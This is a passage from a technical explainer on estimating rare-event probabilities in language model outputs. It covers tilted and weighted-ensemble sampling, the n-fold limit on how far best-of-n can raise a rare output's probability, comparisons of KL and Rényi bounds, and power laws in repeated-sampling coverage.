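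Splitting perturbs activations according to a fitted statistical distribution that real activations don't follow exactly. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to this mismatch. The reference values are also unreliable for the smallest probabilities, because four billion random inputs contain only about four cases of an event with probability $10^{-9}$.

### Tilting the distribution of full responses

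A single next token is far simpler than the failures that matter in use, most of which involve a whole response. In the search for hard-to-read children's stories mentioned earlier, Dorman and colleagues used 100-token completions from TinyStories-8M, an 8-million-parameter model. Their main prompt was "Once upon a time, in a big forest, there lived a rhinoc".

They measured two properties of each completion, which they call observables. One was the logarithm of its probability. The other was the automated readability index, which estimates the age a reader needs to be from the average number of characters per word and words per sentence:

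$$\text{ARI} = 4.71 \cdot \frac{\text{characters}}{\text{words}} + 0.5 \cdot \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 21.43$$

Text that scores 1 suits a child of five or six, and text that scores 14 suits a university student. High scores are a harmless stand-in for misbehavior, since the model is supposed to write for children.

To reach extreme scores, Dorman and colleagues tilted the distribution. For an observable $\phi$ and a bias $\lambda$, the tilted probability of a completion $y$ is

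$$P_\lambda(y) = \frac{e^{-\lambda \phi(y)}\,P(y)}{Z(\lambda)}$$

where $Z(\lambda)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. With $\lambda = -1$, for example, a completion that scores ten points higher than another gains a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, relative to it. Completions with the same score keep their relative probabilities, so the tilt favors difficult text without favoring any particular kind of difficult text.

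Nobody can sample from the tilted distribution directly, because the score depends on the finished text. Dorman and colleagues used transition path sampling, a technique from chemical physics. The method starts with an ordinary completion, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending. If the new version moves the score in the favored direction, it replaces the old one. Otherwise, it does so only with probability $e^{-\lambda(\phi_{\text{new}} - \phi_{\text{old}})}$. With $\lambda = -1$, a new version that scores two points lower replaces the old one about 14% of the time. Over many steps, the completions come to follow the tilted distribution.

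They tested ten strengths of bias in each direction. At each strength, they ran several parallel chains of 40,000 steps each. They discarded the first tenth of every run and any strength at which the chains disagreed too much.

Each biased run shows the relative frequencies of scores within its own range, but not their absolute probabilities, because the constant $Z(\lambda)$ is unknown. Neighboring runs overlap, so they can be put on the same scale. For example, if ordinary samples cover scores up to 8 and a biased run covers 6 to 12, matching them between 6 and 8 sets the scale of the biased run. The multistate Bennett acceptance ratio, a standard method from computational chemistry, estimates all the constants together and combines the runs into one estimate of the original distribution.

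Dorman and colleagues compared the result with 4.2 million completions sampled directly, which used the same number of tokens, about 400 million. Direct sampling can't measure probabilities much below one in 4.2 million, or $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$, and it produced no samples at many of the extreme scores. The combined runs covered the whole range of scores and reached densities orders of magnitude lower. When the score was readability, they reached values well beyond those found in the training data.

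The estimates at the far ends of these curves are imprecise. When Dorman and colleagues compared full runs with runs of half the length, some of the extreme estimates changed by nearly their own value, and they conclude that the extreme estimates are probably right to the order of magnitude. Strongly biased runs also tended to get stuck on repetitive text, since almost any new ending would be easier to read. With one of the other prompts, the biased runs reached no further than direct sampling at one end of the range.

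*Iterative Unalignment* raises the more serious objection that nobody has an independent value to compare the lowest estimates with. In the paper's tests on events with known probabilities, the method found no cases of those rarer than about $10^{-5}$. These were yes-or-no events. Dorman and colleagues explain that tilting suits such events badly, because it works by moving the samples gradually toward higher scores, and a yes-or-no event has no intermediate scores. They suggest tilting toward a related quantity that varies gradually, such as the number of suspicious words.

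### Harmful responses from larger models

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to five open-weight chat models, including Llama 3.1 8B. For each model, they made an altered version that gives harmful responses more often, and blended it with the original to keep the importance weights stable. A separate model judged which responses were harmful. The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around $10^{-4}$ from 500 responses.

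The check on these estimates was 10,000 direct samples per query, which contain on average one case of an event with probability $10^{-4}$, so lower estimates went unchecked. For one question to Microsoft's Phi-4, the method put the probability of a harmful answer at $5 \times 10^{-12}$, and at $1.5 \times 10^{-3}$ after an innocent rewording. The second figure is easy to confirm by sampling, but the first might be off by several orders of magnitude without anyone noticing. Even with an error that large, the estimate for one wording would be a poor guide to the next. A later section covers how to extrapolate from tested queries to untested ones.

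Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model rather than an altered one. They generate many partial responses at once, each with a weight, and pause at checkpoints to redistribute computation among them. Suppose there are 1,000 partial responses with a weight of 0.001 each, and ten look as if they might turn toxic. The algorithm replaces those ten, which together carry 1% of the weight, with 500 copies that share this 1%, so each copy has a weight of 0.00002. It thins the other 990 down to 500 that share the remaining 99%. The copies then diverge because the model samples each continuation at random. Three such rounds, each singling out 1% of the weight, would reach an event as rare as one in a million.

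The final estimate is the total weight of the responses that count as the event. Liu and colleagues prove that it is correct on average however the partial responses are grouped. Poor grouping does make it noisier. They found it best to group by the model's activations early on, when the text is too short to reveal much, and by the toxicity score later.

One test of the weighted-ensemble method used toxic stories from a TinyStories model with 33 million parameters. For one prompt, about a million direct samples gave a probability of $1.24 \times 10^{-5}$. With the best grouping, the average of 40 weighted-ensemble runs of 14,336 samples each was within 1% of that estimate. With the same number of samples, Angell and colleagues' method was 35% too high, and random grouping was 73% too high.

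The 1% is partly luck. A million samples at that rate contain only 13 cases, so the reference value is uncertain by more than a quarter. Single runs also had a standard deviation of $2.1 \times 10^{-5}$, which is larger than the probability being estimated. Direct sampling with the same budget would have a standard deviation of $2.9 \times 10^{-5}$. Weighted ensembles thus halve the number of samples needed, which is useful but far less than the reduction by a factor of 10 to 20 that Angell and colleagues report for their method. In this test, the estimates from that method varied more than those from direct sampling would.

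Liu and colleagues estimated the probability of harmful responses from Llama 3.1 8B with five runs of 1,024 samples each. The table shows the error of each five-run average relative to the estimate from 10,000 direct samples.

| Type of request | Direct estimate | Error, weighted ensemble | Error, Angell and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 14% | 31% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.8% | 16% | 44% |
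| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 26% | 129% |

These events are common enough to estimate by direct sampling. Five runs would produce about 130 cases of disinformation, giving a typical error of 9%. In the table, weighted ensembles do better than a competing method, but this is not evidence that they beat direct sampling on a model of this size.

Ensembles have their clearest advantage when the definition of the event changes after sampling. For another prompt, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold from 5 to 3, which raised the directly measured probability from $4.4 \times 10^{-5}$ to $2.9 \times 10^{-4}$. When they reused the old samples, a weighted ensemble's estimate was still within about 1% of the measured value, while the error of Angell and colleagues' method grew from 3% to 58%. The altered model in that method had specialized in the most toxic stories and produced too few of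 the milder ones that now counted.

### Events that researchers can check

The most thoroughly verified estimates concern harmless events. *Iterative Unalignment* uses events such as "this word appears somewhere in the response", because their probabilities can be estimated even if the word never appears in a sample. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token, including the target. Summing the target's probabilities along a sampled response, until the target first appears, gives an unbiased estimate of the event's probability. If the target has a probability of about $10^{-10}$ at each of ten steps, the estimate is about $10^{-9}$.

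The study then retrained copies of GPT-2 Small and Google's Gemma 2 (2.6 billion parameters) to produce the target more often, while penalizing them for drifting too far from the original. For events with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$, importance sampling from these copies was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with training included. On GPT-2, 95% of estimates from 128 samples were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is accurate enough to tell one in a million from one in a billion, which is often enough to make a decision.

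It is unknown whether this carries over to harmful responses, because there is no comparable shortcut for computing their probabilities. According to the paper, building realistic, rare and verifiable test events is a research topic in its own right.

Estimating the probability of a harm requires a program that can detect it. Wu and Hilton suggest defining "the model writes buggy code" as GPT-4 answering yes when asked whether the code has bugs. This makes the event computable, but the estimate then measures how often GPT-4 answers yes. As with the proof-checking program in the previous section, false alarms can outnumber the rare event. If the judge wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless outputs, the estimate for a one-in-a-million harm will be about 100 times too high. A judge that misses a subtle kind of harm makes the estimate too low, and better sampling corrects neither error.

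Inventive outputs, such as correct proofs of a theorem that nobody has proved, pose a different difficulty. A proof checker can verify a complete proof, but it doesn't give the partial scores that tilting and splitting need. Importance sampling would need an altered model that already finds such proofs, in all the forms the base model might produce. Until someone finds a proof, the only available measurement is the upper limit of $3/m$ from $m$ failed attempts. If someone does find one, the probability of its exact wording is only a lower limit on the probability of all correct proofs, and probably too low to be useful.

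## How far best-of-n can raise the probability of a rare output

An upper limit on the base probability of an output class, such as the $3/m$ from a clean test, also limits how often that class can appear after selection. In best-of-n, the simplest form of selection, a model generates $n$ independent responses to one prompt, and the user gets the one that a scorer ranks highest. This can make an output at most $n$ times as likely, however good the scorer is. Much of the research on best-of-n measures its effect by KL divergence instead, which gives a far weaker limit for rare outputs.

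### The distribution of the winning response

Suppose no two outputs have the same score. Arrange them along a line from 0 to 1 in order of increasing score, giving each a segment as long as its base probability. Sampling from the model is then equivalent to picking a point on the line uniformly at random and returning the output whose segment contains it. Segments further to the right belong to outputs with higher scores, so best-of-n is equivalent to picking $n$ points this way and returning the output whose segment contains the rightmost one.

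The rightmost point lies at or below a position $\tau$ only if all $n$ points do, which has probability $\tau^n$. The segment of an output $y$ runs from $F^-(y)$ to $F(y)$, where $F^-(y)$ is the chance that one sample scores strictly lower than $y$, and $F(y)$ is the chance that it scores no higher. The probability that best-of-n returns $y$ is therefore

$$P_n(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives this derivation. If several outputs tie, as when a test suite only passes or fails code, they share one segment and the formula gives the probability of the whole group. Picking at random among tied samples leaves the relative probabilities within the group unchanged.

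The table applies the formula to the four-word example from the first section, with $n = 4$ and a scorer that prefers the less common words.

| Word, lowest score first | Base probability | Segment | Probability under best-of-4 | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0 to 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| the | 0.33 | 0.44 to 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| your | 0.15 | 0.77 to 0.92 | 0.36 | 2.4 |
| that | 0.08 | 0.92 to 1 | 0.28 | 3.5 |

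The scorer likes "that" best, but "your" wins more often, because four samples contain "that" only 28% of the time.

### The n-fold limit

To see how large the amplification can get, factor the difference of powers. Writing $b$ for $F(y)$ and $a$ for $F^-(y)$,

$$b^n - a^n = (b-a)\left(b^{n-1} + b^{n-2}a + \dots + a^{n-1}\right)$$

The first factor, $b - a$, is the base probability of $y$. The second is a sum of $n$ terms, each at most 1, so the new probability is at most $n$ times the base probability.

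The same limit holds however the sample is chosen, whether by a reward model, a proof checker or a committee of experts. A procedure that returns one of $n$ samples can return a member of a class only if at least one sample belongs to that class. If the class has base probability $p$, the chance of that is $1-(1-p)^n$, which is never more than $np$.

Best-of-n reaches the limit $1-(1-p)^n$ exactly when the scorer ranks every member of the class above everything else. The class then occupies the interval from $1-p$ to 1 on the line. A proof checker that accepts all correct proofs and nothing else meets this condition. For the running example, with $p = 10^{-6}$, best-of-1,000 returns a member of the class 0.09995% of the time, an amplification of 999.5. With a million samples, the amplification is about 632,000. As the number of samples grows further, it levels off at a million, because a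 probability can't exceed 1.

If the scorer prefers other outputs to the class, more samples can make the class rarer. When every single output is very improbable, $F$ and $F^-$ are almost equal, and the amplification is close to $nF^{n-1}$. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) uses this form. For an output that scores higher than 99% of samples, best-of-100 makes it about 37 times as likely as in a single sample. Best-of-1,000 makes it 23 times less likely, since a thousand samples nearly always include one that scores higher. The output's probability peaks when $n$ is about $1/(1-F)$, which is 100 here.

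At the bottom of the ranking, the effect is extreme. Best-of-n returns a member of the lowest-ranked class only if all $n$ samples belong to it, which has probability $p^n$. If the running example is a harmful failure and the scorer ranks every such response last, choosing between just two samples cuts its probability from one in a million to one in a trillion. Someone estimating how often a class will appear after selection therefore needs to know where the scorer places it, as well as $p$ and $n$. (The next section covers scorers that misplace some outputs.)

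### The KL formula

Researchers usually summarize the effect of best-of-n in one expression for the KL divergence from the base distribution:

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The divergence formula comes from the line of segments. A single random point has a uniform density of 1 on the line, and the rightmost of $n$ points has density $nv^{n-1}$ at position $v$. The divergence between the two is the average of $\log(nv^{n-1})$ over positions of the rightmost point. This equals $\log n$ plus $(n-1)$ times the average of $\log v$. The average of $\log v$ is $-1/n$, so the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

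Beirami and colleagues cite six papers, dated 2020 to 2024, that treated this formula as the exact divergence for language models. It is exact for positions on the line, but the user sees only the output, and all points in the same segment give the same output. Beirami and colleagues proved that the true divergence is therefore never greater than the formula's value, and is usually smaller. Their proof considers each segment separately. Within a segment, the density $nv^{n-1}$ rises from left to right, but the output's probability depends only on the average density over the segment. Replacing a varying density with its average can only lower the segment's contribution to the divergence.

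Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave a shorter proof of the same bound. By the data processing inequality, discarding information can't increase the KL divergence between two distributions, and going from the position to the output discards the position within the segment. His version also allows different outputs to have the same score. The formula is exact when there are infinitely many outputs and their scores vary continuously, so no segment has any length.

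In the four-word example, the formula gives 0.64 nats and the true value is 0.58. Beirami and colleagues proved that the gap is at most

$$2n(n-1)\sum_y P(y)^2$$

The sum is the chance that two samples are identical, and $n(n-1)/2$ is the number of pairs among $n$ samples. So the gap is at most four times the expected number of identical pairs, and the formula is accurate as long as samples rarely repeat. If no response has a probability above $10^{-18}$, the error for best-of-1,000 is below $2 \times 10^{-12}$ nats. The error can be large for short factual answers. Beirami and colleagues found that with Google's Gemma 9B and the question "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already quite inaccurate at around 20 samples.

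In the simplest case, a model has two equally likely outputs and the scorer prefers one. Best-of-n returns the worse output with probability $2^{-n}$, so the better one can at most double in probability, and the KL divergence of the best-of-n distribution from the original model never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. The formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$, however, gives 1.40 nats for ten samples and 5.9 for a thousand, and it grows without limit as $n$ increases.

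A second case, more relevant to rare outputs, is a model with five possible outputs. The best has a probability of $10^{-4}$, and the other four share the rest equally. Beirami and colleagues plotted the divergence for this model. The table gives values calculated from its probabilities.

| Samples | KL formula (nats) | True KL (nats) | Chance of returning the best output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.16 | 0.1% |
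| 100 | 3.62 | 1.41 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 1.82 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 5.67 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 10.51 | 9.21 | 99.995% |

The divergence first levels off near $\log 4$, or 1.39 nats, as best-of-n comes to select mostly the second-best output, which has a base probability of about a quarter. It rises steeply once $n$ approaches $10^4$ and the best output starts to appear among the samples. With several rare outputs of increasing quality, the divergence rises in several such steps. In another of the paper's examples, the steep rises come at around 1,000 and 100,000 samples.

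Going from 10 to 100 samples makes the best output ten times as likely but barely changes the true divergence, so someone who looked only at the divergence might conclude that further sampling was pointless. Beirami and colleagues offer an estimator that uses the base probability of the response that best-of-n returned, and on average it closely tracks the true divergence. Single estimates vary widely in cases like this one because they depend on whether the rare output was among the samples.

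### What a KL figure allows for a rare class

For best-of-1,000 the formula gives $\ln 1{,}000 - 0.999$, which is 5.9 nats or 8.5 bits. Other procedures can have the same divergence, including retraining the model, and they need not respect the n-fold limit. To put as much probability as possible on a rare class for a given divergence, a procedure should raise all members of the class by one factor and lower everything else by another. If the class goes from $p$ to $x$, the divergence is

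$$D = x \ln\frac{x}{p} + (1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-p}$$

With $p = 10^{-6}$ and $D = 5.91$, the solution is $x \approx 0.478$. The class contributes $0.478 \times 13.08$, or 6.25 nats, and the remaining outputs subtract 0.34. A retrained model could therefore give a one-in-a-million response 48% of the time and be only 5.9 nats from the base model.

Best-of-1,000 can return the same class with probability at most $1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000}$, just under 0.1%. The 48% figure is nearly 480 times higher at the same KL. Best-of-n would need about 650,000 samples to reach 48%, which the formula puts at a KL of 12.4 nats.

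The retrained model resembles the half-and-half mixture in the first section, where the average log-ratio stayed low because many responses became only half as likely. Best-of-1,000 spreads about the same divergence over a much larger set of good responses, with most of the benefit going to the best 0.1%. It can't make any response more than 1,000 times as likely.

When training a model with human feedback, developers commonly penalize its KL divergence from an earlier version. Holding that divergence to 5.9 nats does not by itself stop the trained model from giving, about half the time, some response that the earlier version gave one time in a million. The KL figure can't show whether training actually has this effect.

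Rényi divergences are a family of measures that can give more weight to large ratios. The divergence of order $\alpha$ is

$$D_\alpha(q \,\|\, P) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_y q(y)^\alpha P(y)^{1-\alpha}$$

It approaches the KL divergence as $\alpha$ approaches 1. Mroueh proved that for best-of-n it is at most

$$\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\frac{n^\alpha}{\alpha(n-1)+1}$$

Each order above 1 gives its own limit on a rare class. A class that goes from $p$ to $x$ contributes at least $x^\alpha p^{1-\alpha}$ to the sum, so

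$$x \le p^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}\, e^{(\alpha-1)D_\alpha/\alpha}$$

The table gives the results for best-of-1,000 and the running example.

| Order $\alpha$ | Bound on the divergence (nats) | Most probability the class could have |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 5.91 | 48% |
| 2 | 6.22 | 2.2% |
| 10 | 6.65 | 0.16% |
| 100 | 6.86 | 0.102% |
| Limit as $\alpha$ grows | 6.91 | 0.1% |

The divergences differ by only one nat, but the limits on the class's probability fall by a factor of nearly 500. As $\alpha$ grows, Mroueh's bound approaches $\log n$ and the divergence approaches the logarithm of the largest probability ratio for any output, so the limiting case is again that no output becomes more than $n$ times as likely. A developer who can publish only one figure about rare outputs should publish this largest ratio.

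Measures that concentrate on typical outputs instead lead people to overestimate how likely rare outputs become. Best-of-1,000 can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million class to at most 0.1%, even though, by another of Mroueh's bounds, it may move as much as 99% of the total probability from some outputs to others.

### Win rate and near-optimality

The win rate is the chance that a response chosen by best-of-n scores higher than one ordinary sample from the same model, counting a tie as half a win. Imagine drawing $n+1$ samples and setting one aside at random as the ordinary sample. Without ties, each is equally likely to be the best of all, so the response from the group of $n$ wins with probability

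$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

Beirami and colleagues proved that ties can only reduce the win rate. If no output has a probability above $\delta$, ties reduce it by at most $(n-1)\delta/2$. With two equally likely outputs, the win rate never exceeds 75%, because the ordinary sample is also the better output half the time.

Four samples give a win rate of 80%, and a thousand give 99.9%. Going from a thousand to a million adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the win rate, but it raises the highest possible probability of the one-in-a-million class from 0.1% to 63%. A developer who stops adding samples when the win rate levels off therefore stops long before the rarest good outputs can become likely, which may be fine for a chat assistant but not for finding a proof.

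Average scores rise slowly too. When the scores of ordinary samples follow a bell curve, Mroueh's bound on the average improvement is $\sqrt{2D}$ standard deviations, where $D$ is the KL divergence from the base model. This is 3.4 standard deviations for a thousand samples and 5.1 for a million. The bound depends on how quickly higher scores become rarer under the base model, and it holds for any procedure with the same KL divergence.

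Gui and colleagues found the distribution with the highest win rate for a given KL divergence. It multiplies each output's base probability by $e^{cF(y)}$ and rescales, where the constant $c$ sets the size of the divergence. Best-of-n multiplies by $nF(y)^{n-1}$ instead, and its win rate is near-optimal. The gap is largest at $n = 2$, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of the time and the optimal distribution wins 67.6%. The result assumes continuous scores, which is a reasonable approximation when every response is very improbable.

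A method can be near-optimal in win rate without being near-optimal for reaching a rare class. The retrained model that gives a one-in-a-million response 48% of the time has about the same KL as best-of-1,000. Even if that response has the highest score, the model's win rate is only 74%, because its responses in the other 52% of cases are no better than ordinary ones. Best-of-1,000 wins 99.9% of the time but almost never returns the rare response. Gui and colleagues' optimal distribution is similarly limited, because at 5.9 nats its constant $c$ and its largest amplification are both about 1,001.

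Gui and colleagues warn that models with equal KL divergence can behave very differently, and their experiments show this for common outputs as well. They trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model to imitate best-of-8 and compared it with two widely used methods of training on human preferences. At similar win rates, the other methods sometimes nearly doubled the average response length, but estimates of the KL divergence did not reflect this change.

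Other papers compare best-of-n with the distribution that has the highest average score, rather than the highest win rate, for a given KL. This is the tilted distribution from the previous section, with a weight of $e^{\beta r(y)}$ for an output with score $r(y)$. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) showed that the two distributions become close for long outputs, assuming that tokens are independent and their scores add up. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, extended this to models whose next token depends on the preceding ones. For short outputs, they found that the two are identical only if the scores follow one particular exponential curve.

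In both papers, $n$ grows exponentially with output length, as the number of samples does in importance sampling. Balasundaram and Rameshwar's theorem also concerns the divergence per token, which can shrink to zero while the divergence for the whole response grows. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that best-of-n and the tilted distribution give a rare output similar probabilities.

All of these results assume the scorer ranks outputs correctly. Sriraman and Block (2026) point out in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that best-of-n, judged by win rate, can still exploit a scorer's errors. They propose a variant that provably avoids this and is still optimal in their statistical sense. They also prove that some earlier alternatives to best-of-n are suboptimal by win rate, so whether best-of-n is optimal depends partly on the choice of measure.

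### Sampling until a response is good enough

Instead of fixing $n$, one can keep sampling until a response reaches a set score. Beirami and colleagues call this rewind-and-repeat. If one sample reaches the threshold with probability $w$, the procedure needs $1/w$ samples on average. It never returns a response below the threshold, and it makes every response above it exactly $1/w$ times as likely. All the log-ratios are then equal, so the KL divergence is exactly

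$$\log\frac{1}{w}$$

Here the KL divergence directly gives the largest ratio. A user who doesn't know $w$ can still estimate the divergence from $M$, the number of samples it took to get an acceptable response. Beirami and colleagues proved that the estimate $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/(M-1)$ is correct on average.

If only members of the one-in-a-million class reach the threshold, the procedure always returns one, after a million samples on average. Best-of-n with a fixed million samples fails 37% of the time, and it uses all of them even when the first was already a correct proof. The stopping rule makes better use of the samples, but the chance of returning a member of the class is still at most $p$ times the average number of samples. The user must also know what threshold to set, because the procedure runs forever if no output can reach it.

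For a given KL, best-of-n has the better win rate. The threshold procedure wins with probability $1 - w/2$. At the 5.9 nats of best-of-1,000, $w$ is about 1 in 368, so the procedure loses 0.14% of comparisons against 0.1% for best-of-n. It also needs only 368 samples on average. Beirami and colleagues accordingly judge it the more effective way to raise scores with a given amount of computation, and best-of-n the better choice when the aim is to stay close to the base model. At this equal KL, the largest possible amplification is 368 for one procedure and 1,000 for the other. (If the threshold admits a fixed top fraction of responses, the procedure is a quantilizer, which a later section discusses.)

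### Soft best-of-n

Always picking the highest-scoring sample is risky when the scorer is unreliable. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes an alternative that draws $n$ samples and picks one at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\beta r(y)}$. At $\beta = 0$, every sample is equally likely to be picked, so the output follows the base distribution. As $\beta$ grows, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n.

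For a fixed $\beta$, the divergence between soft best-of-n and the tilted distribution shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, but for rare classes the $n$ required can be very large. Suppose a proof checker gives correct proofs a score of 1 and everything else 0, correct proofs have a base probability of one in a million, and $\beta = 13.8$. Since $e^{13.8}$ is about a million, the tilted distribution gives correct proofs about half the probability. A thousand samples contain a correct proof at most 0.1% of the time, so no selection rule can return one more often than that. The paper's bound on the divergence in this case is $\ln(1 + 250{,}000/n)$, which becomes small only when $n$ is well above 250,000.

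Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, analyzed soft best-of-n with calibrated scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are spread evenly over that range for ordinary samples. They proved that its KL divergence from the base is at most

$$\log\frac{n}{1+(n-1)e^{-\beta}}$$

For $n = 1{,}000$ and $\beta = 5$, the bound is 4.9 nats. As $\beta$ grows, the bound approaches $\log n$, which for large $n$ is almost one nat above the older formula for ordinary best-of-n. Aminian and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is looser in that limit and leave a tighter one to future work.

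The fraction inside the logarithm is more useful for rare outputs than the KL bound because it also limits how much more likely any single output can become, as follows from the exact distribution in the 2025 paper. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $\beta = 5$, no output can become more than 129 times as likely, and the limit never exceeds $e^5$, about 148, for any number of samples. If the scores are calibrated, soft best-of-n at $\beta = 5$ with many samples makes even the highest-scoring outputs only about five times as likely. Smoothing therefore protects against a scorer that overrates a rare bad response, but it also removes nearly all of the method's ability to find a rare good one.

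Aminian and colleagues also studied how far the average true quality of the chosen response falls short of the best possible. Suppose the scorer is perfect, the best outputs have a total base probability of $p$, and they are better than everything else by a margin of at least $\gamma$. The shortfall of best-of-n is then at least

$$\gamma(1-p)^n$$

which is the margin times the chance that none of the $n$ samples is one of the best. For a one-in-a-million class and a thousand samples, that leaves 99.9% of the margin.

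With an imperfect scorer, their upper bound on the shortfall includes the scorer's largest error multiplied by a factor that grows as $1/\sqrt{p}$. If the base probability $p$ is one in a million both for the outputs the scorer rates highest and for the truly best outputs, that factor is 2,000. The bound then guarantees nothing unless the scorer's error never exceeds 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1. In their experiments with the small model OLMo 2 1B, a weak scorer made the chosen responses worse as $n$ became large, and soft selection reduced the damage.

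## What repeated sampling finds with good and bad scorers

Best-of-n works only if a good output is among the samples and the scorer picks it. Researchers therefore measure these two conditions separately. Coverage, also called pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ samples is correct. The other measure is how often the scorer then picks a correct sample. Extra samples never reduce coverage, but they can make the final choice worse.

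### How coverage grows

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled a range of models up to 10,000 times per problem. For almost every model and task, coverage kept rising as they drew more samples.

| Model and task | One sample | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, software repairs | 15.9% | 56% (250 samples) |
| Pythia 160M, competition mathematics | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 samples) |
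| Gemma 2B, competitive programming | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 samples) |
| Pythia, eight sizes, competitive programming | 0% | 0% (10,000 samples) |

The software tasks come from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of bugs reported in real code that uses each project's own tests to check repairs. With 250 attempts, a weaker model beat the best system of the time, which solved 43% in a single attempt. Five attempts by the weaker model also solved slightly more tasks than a single attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at about a fifth of the price.

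Many of Pythia's successes in mathematics were probably lucky guesses at a short number, because only the final answer counted and a model with 160 million parameters can hardly do competition mathematics. For a stronger model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions to school mathematics problems that had correct answers, and judged the reasoning sound in over 90% of them.

To estimate coverage for one problem, researchers usually draw $N$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute the chance that a random $k$ of the $N$ include at least one of them:

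$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

A problem with no correct sample among the $N$ gets a value of zero for every $k$, so measured coverage can miss success rates below $1/N$, just as a test with no observed failures can miss failure rates that low.

### Why the average follows a power law

For a single problem with success probability $p$, the chance $(1-p)^k$ that all $k$ samples fail shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows. The average failure rate across a benchmark, however, often shrinks only as a power of $k$, so each tenfold increase in samples removes about the same proportion of the remaining failures. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed that both patterns can hold if enough problems have success probabilities close to zero.

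The simplest case is a benchmark whose success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance that all $k$ samples fail is then

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

The table compares this with a benchmark where every problem has a success probability of 50%.

| Samples per problem | Unsolved, all problems at 50% | Unsolved, evenly spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
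| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| 100 | practically none | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | practically none | 0.1% |

If the problems' success probabilities are evenly spread, those still unsolved after $k$ samples are mostly the ones with a probability not much above $1/k$. Their share of the benchmark is roughly proportional to $1/k$, which produces the power law.

More generally, suppose the density of success probabilities near zero is $Cp^{b-1}$. For small $p$, $(1-p)^k$ is close to $e^{-pk}$, so the average failure rate for large $k$ is about

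$$\int_0^\infty C p^{b-1} e^{-pk}\,dp = C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$$

where $\Gamma(b)$ is a constant that depends only on $b$. The even spread has $b = 1$. With $b = 1/2$, more problems crowd near zero, and halving the unsolved share takes four times as many samples. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions: if average failures follow a power law, the density near zero must have this form.

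Both patterns held in data from Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems, and in attempts to get commercial models to answer 159 harmful requests. The one exception was Llama 3 8B Instruct. It answered every harmful request within the sampling budget, so no request had a success probability near zero, and its average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

A smooth coverage curve is therefore weak evidence about any particular problem. The next tenfold increase in samples might solve half of the remaining problems but leave a given one unsolved because its success probability per sample is $10^{-9}$. If some problems have a success probability of exactly zero, for example because truncation excludes every solution, coverage levels off below 100% and the power law breaks down. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend fitting a distribution to the problems' individual success probabilities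 instead of fitting a line to the average. On synthetic data, this reduced the error in the estimated exponent about tenfold. The forecast still depends on an assumption about probabilities too small for anyone to have measured.

### Does reinforcement learning add solutions?

Developers commonly train models on mathematics and code by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Like best-of-n, this favors whatever the checker accepts. But the change to the model is permanent, and over many updates it can raise an output's probability far more than $n$-fold.

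Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that reinforcement learning only makes the rarer solutions of the original (base) model common. Trained models did better with one sample per problem, but base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of samples in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 samples. In another experiment, training raised accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 samples steadily fell.

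An example with two problems shows how training can raise average accuracy but lower coverage. Suppose the base model solves problem A once in 100 samples and problem B once in 200. Training raises the success rate on A to one in two and lowers the rate on B to one in 100,000. Average accuracy rises from 0.75% to 25%, but average coverage at 256 samples falls from 82% to 50%.

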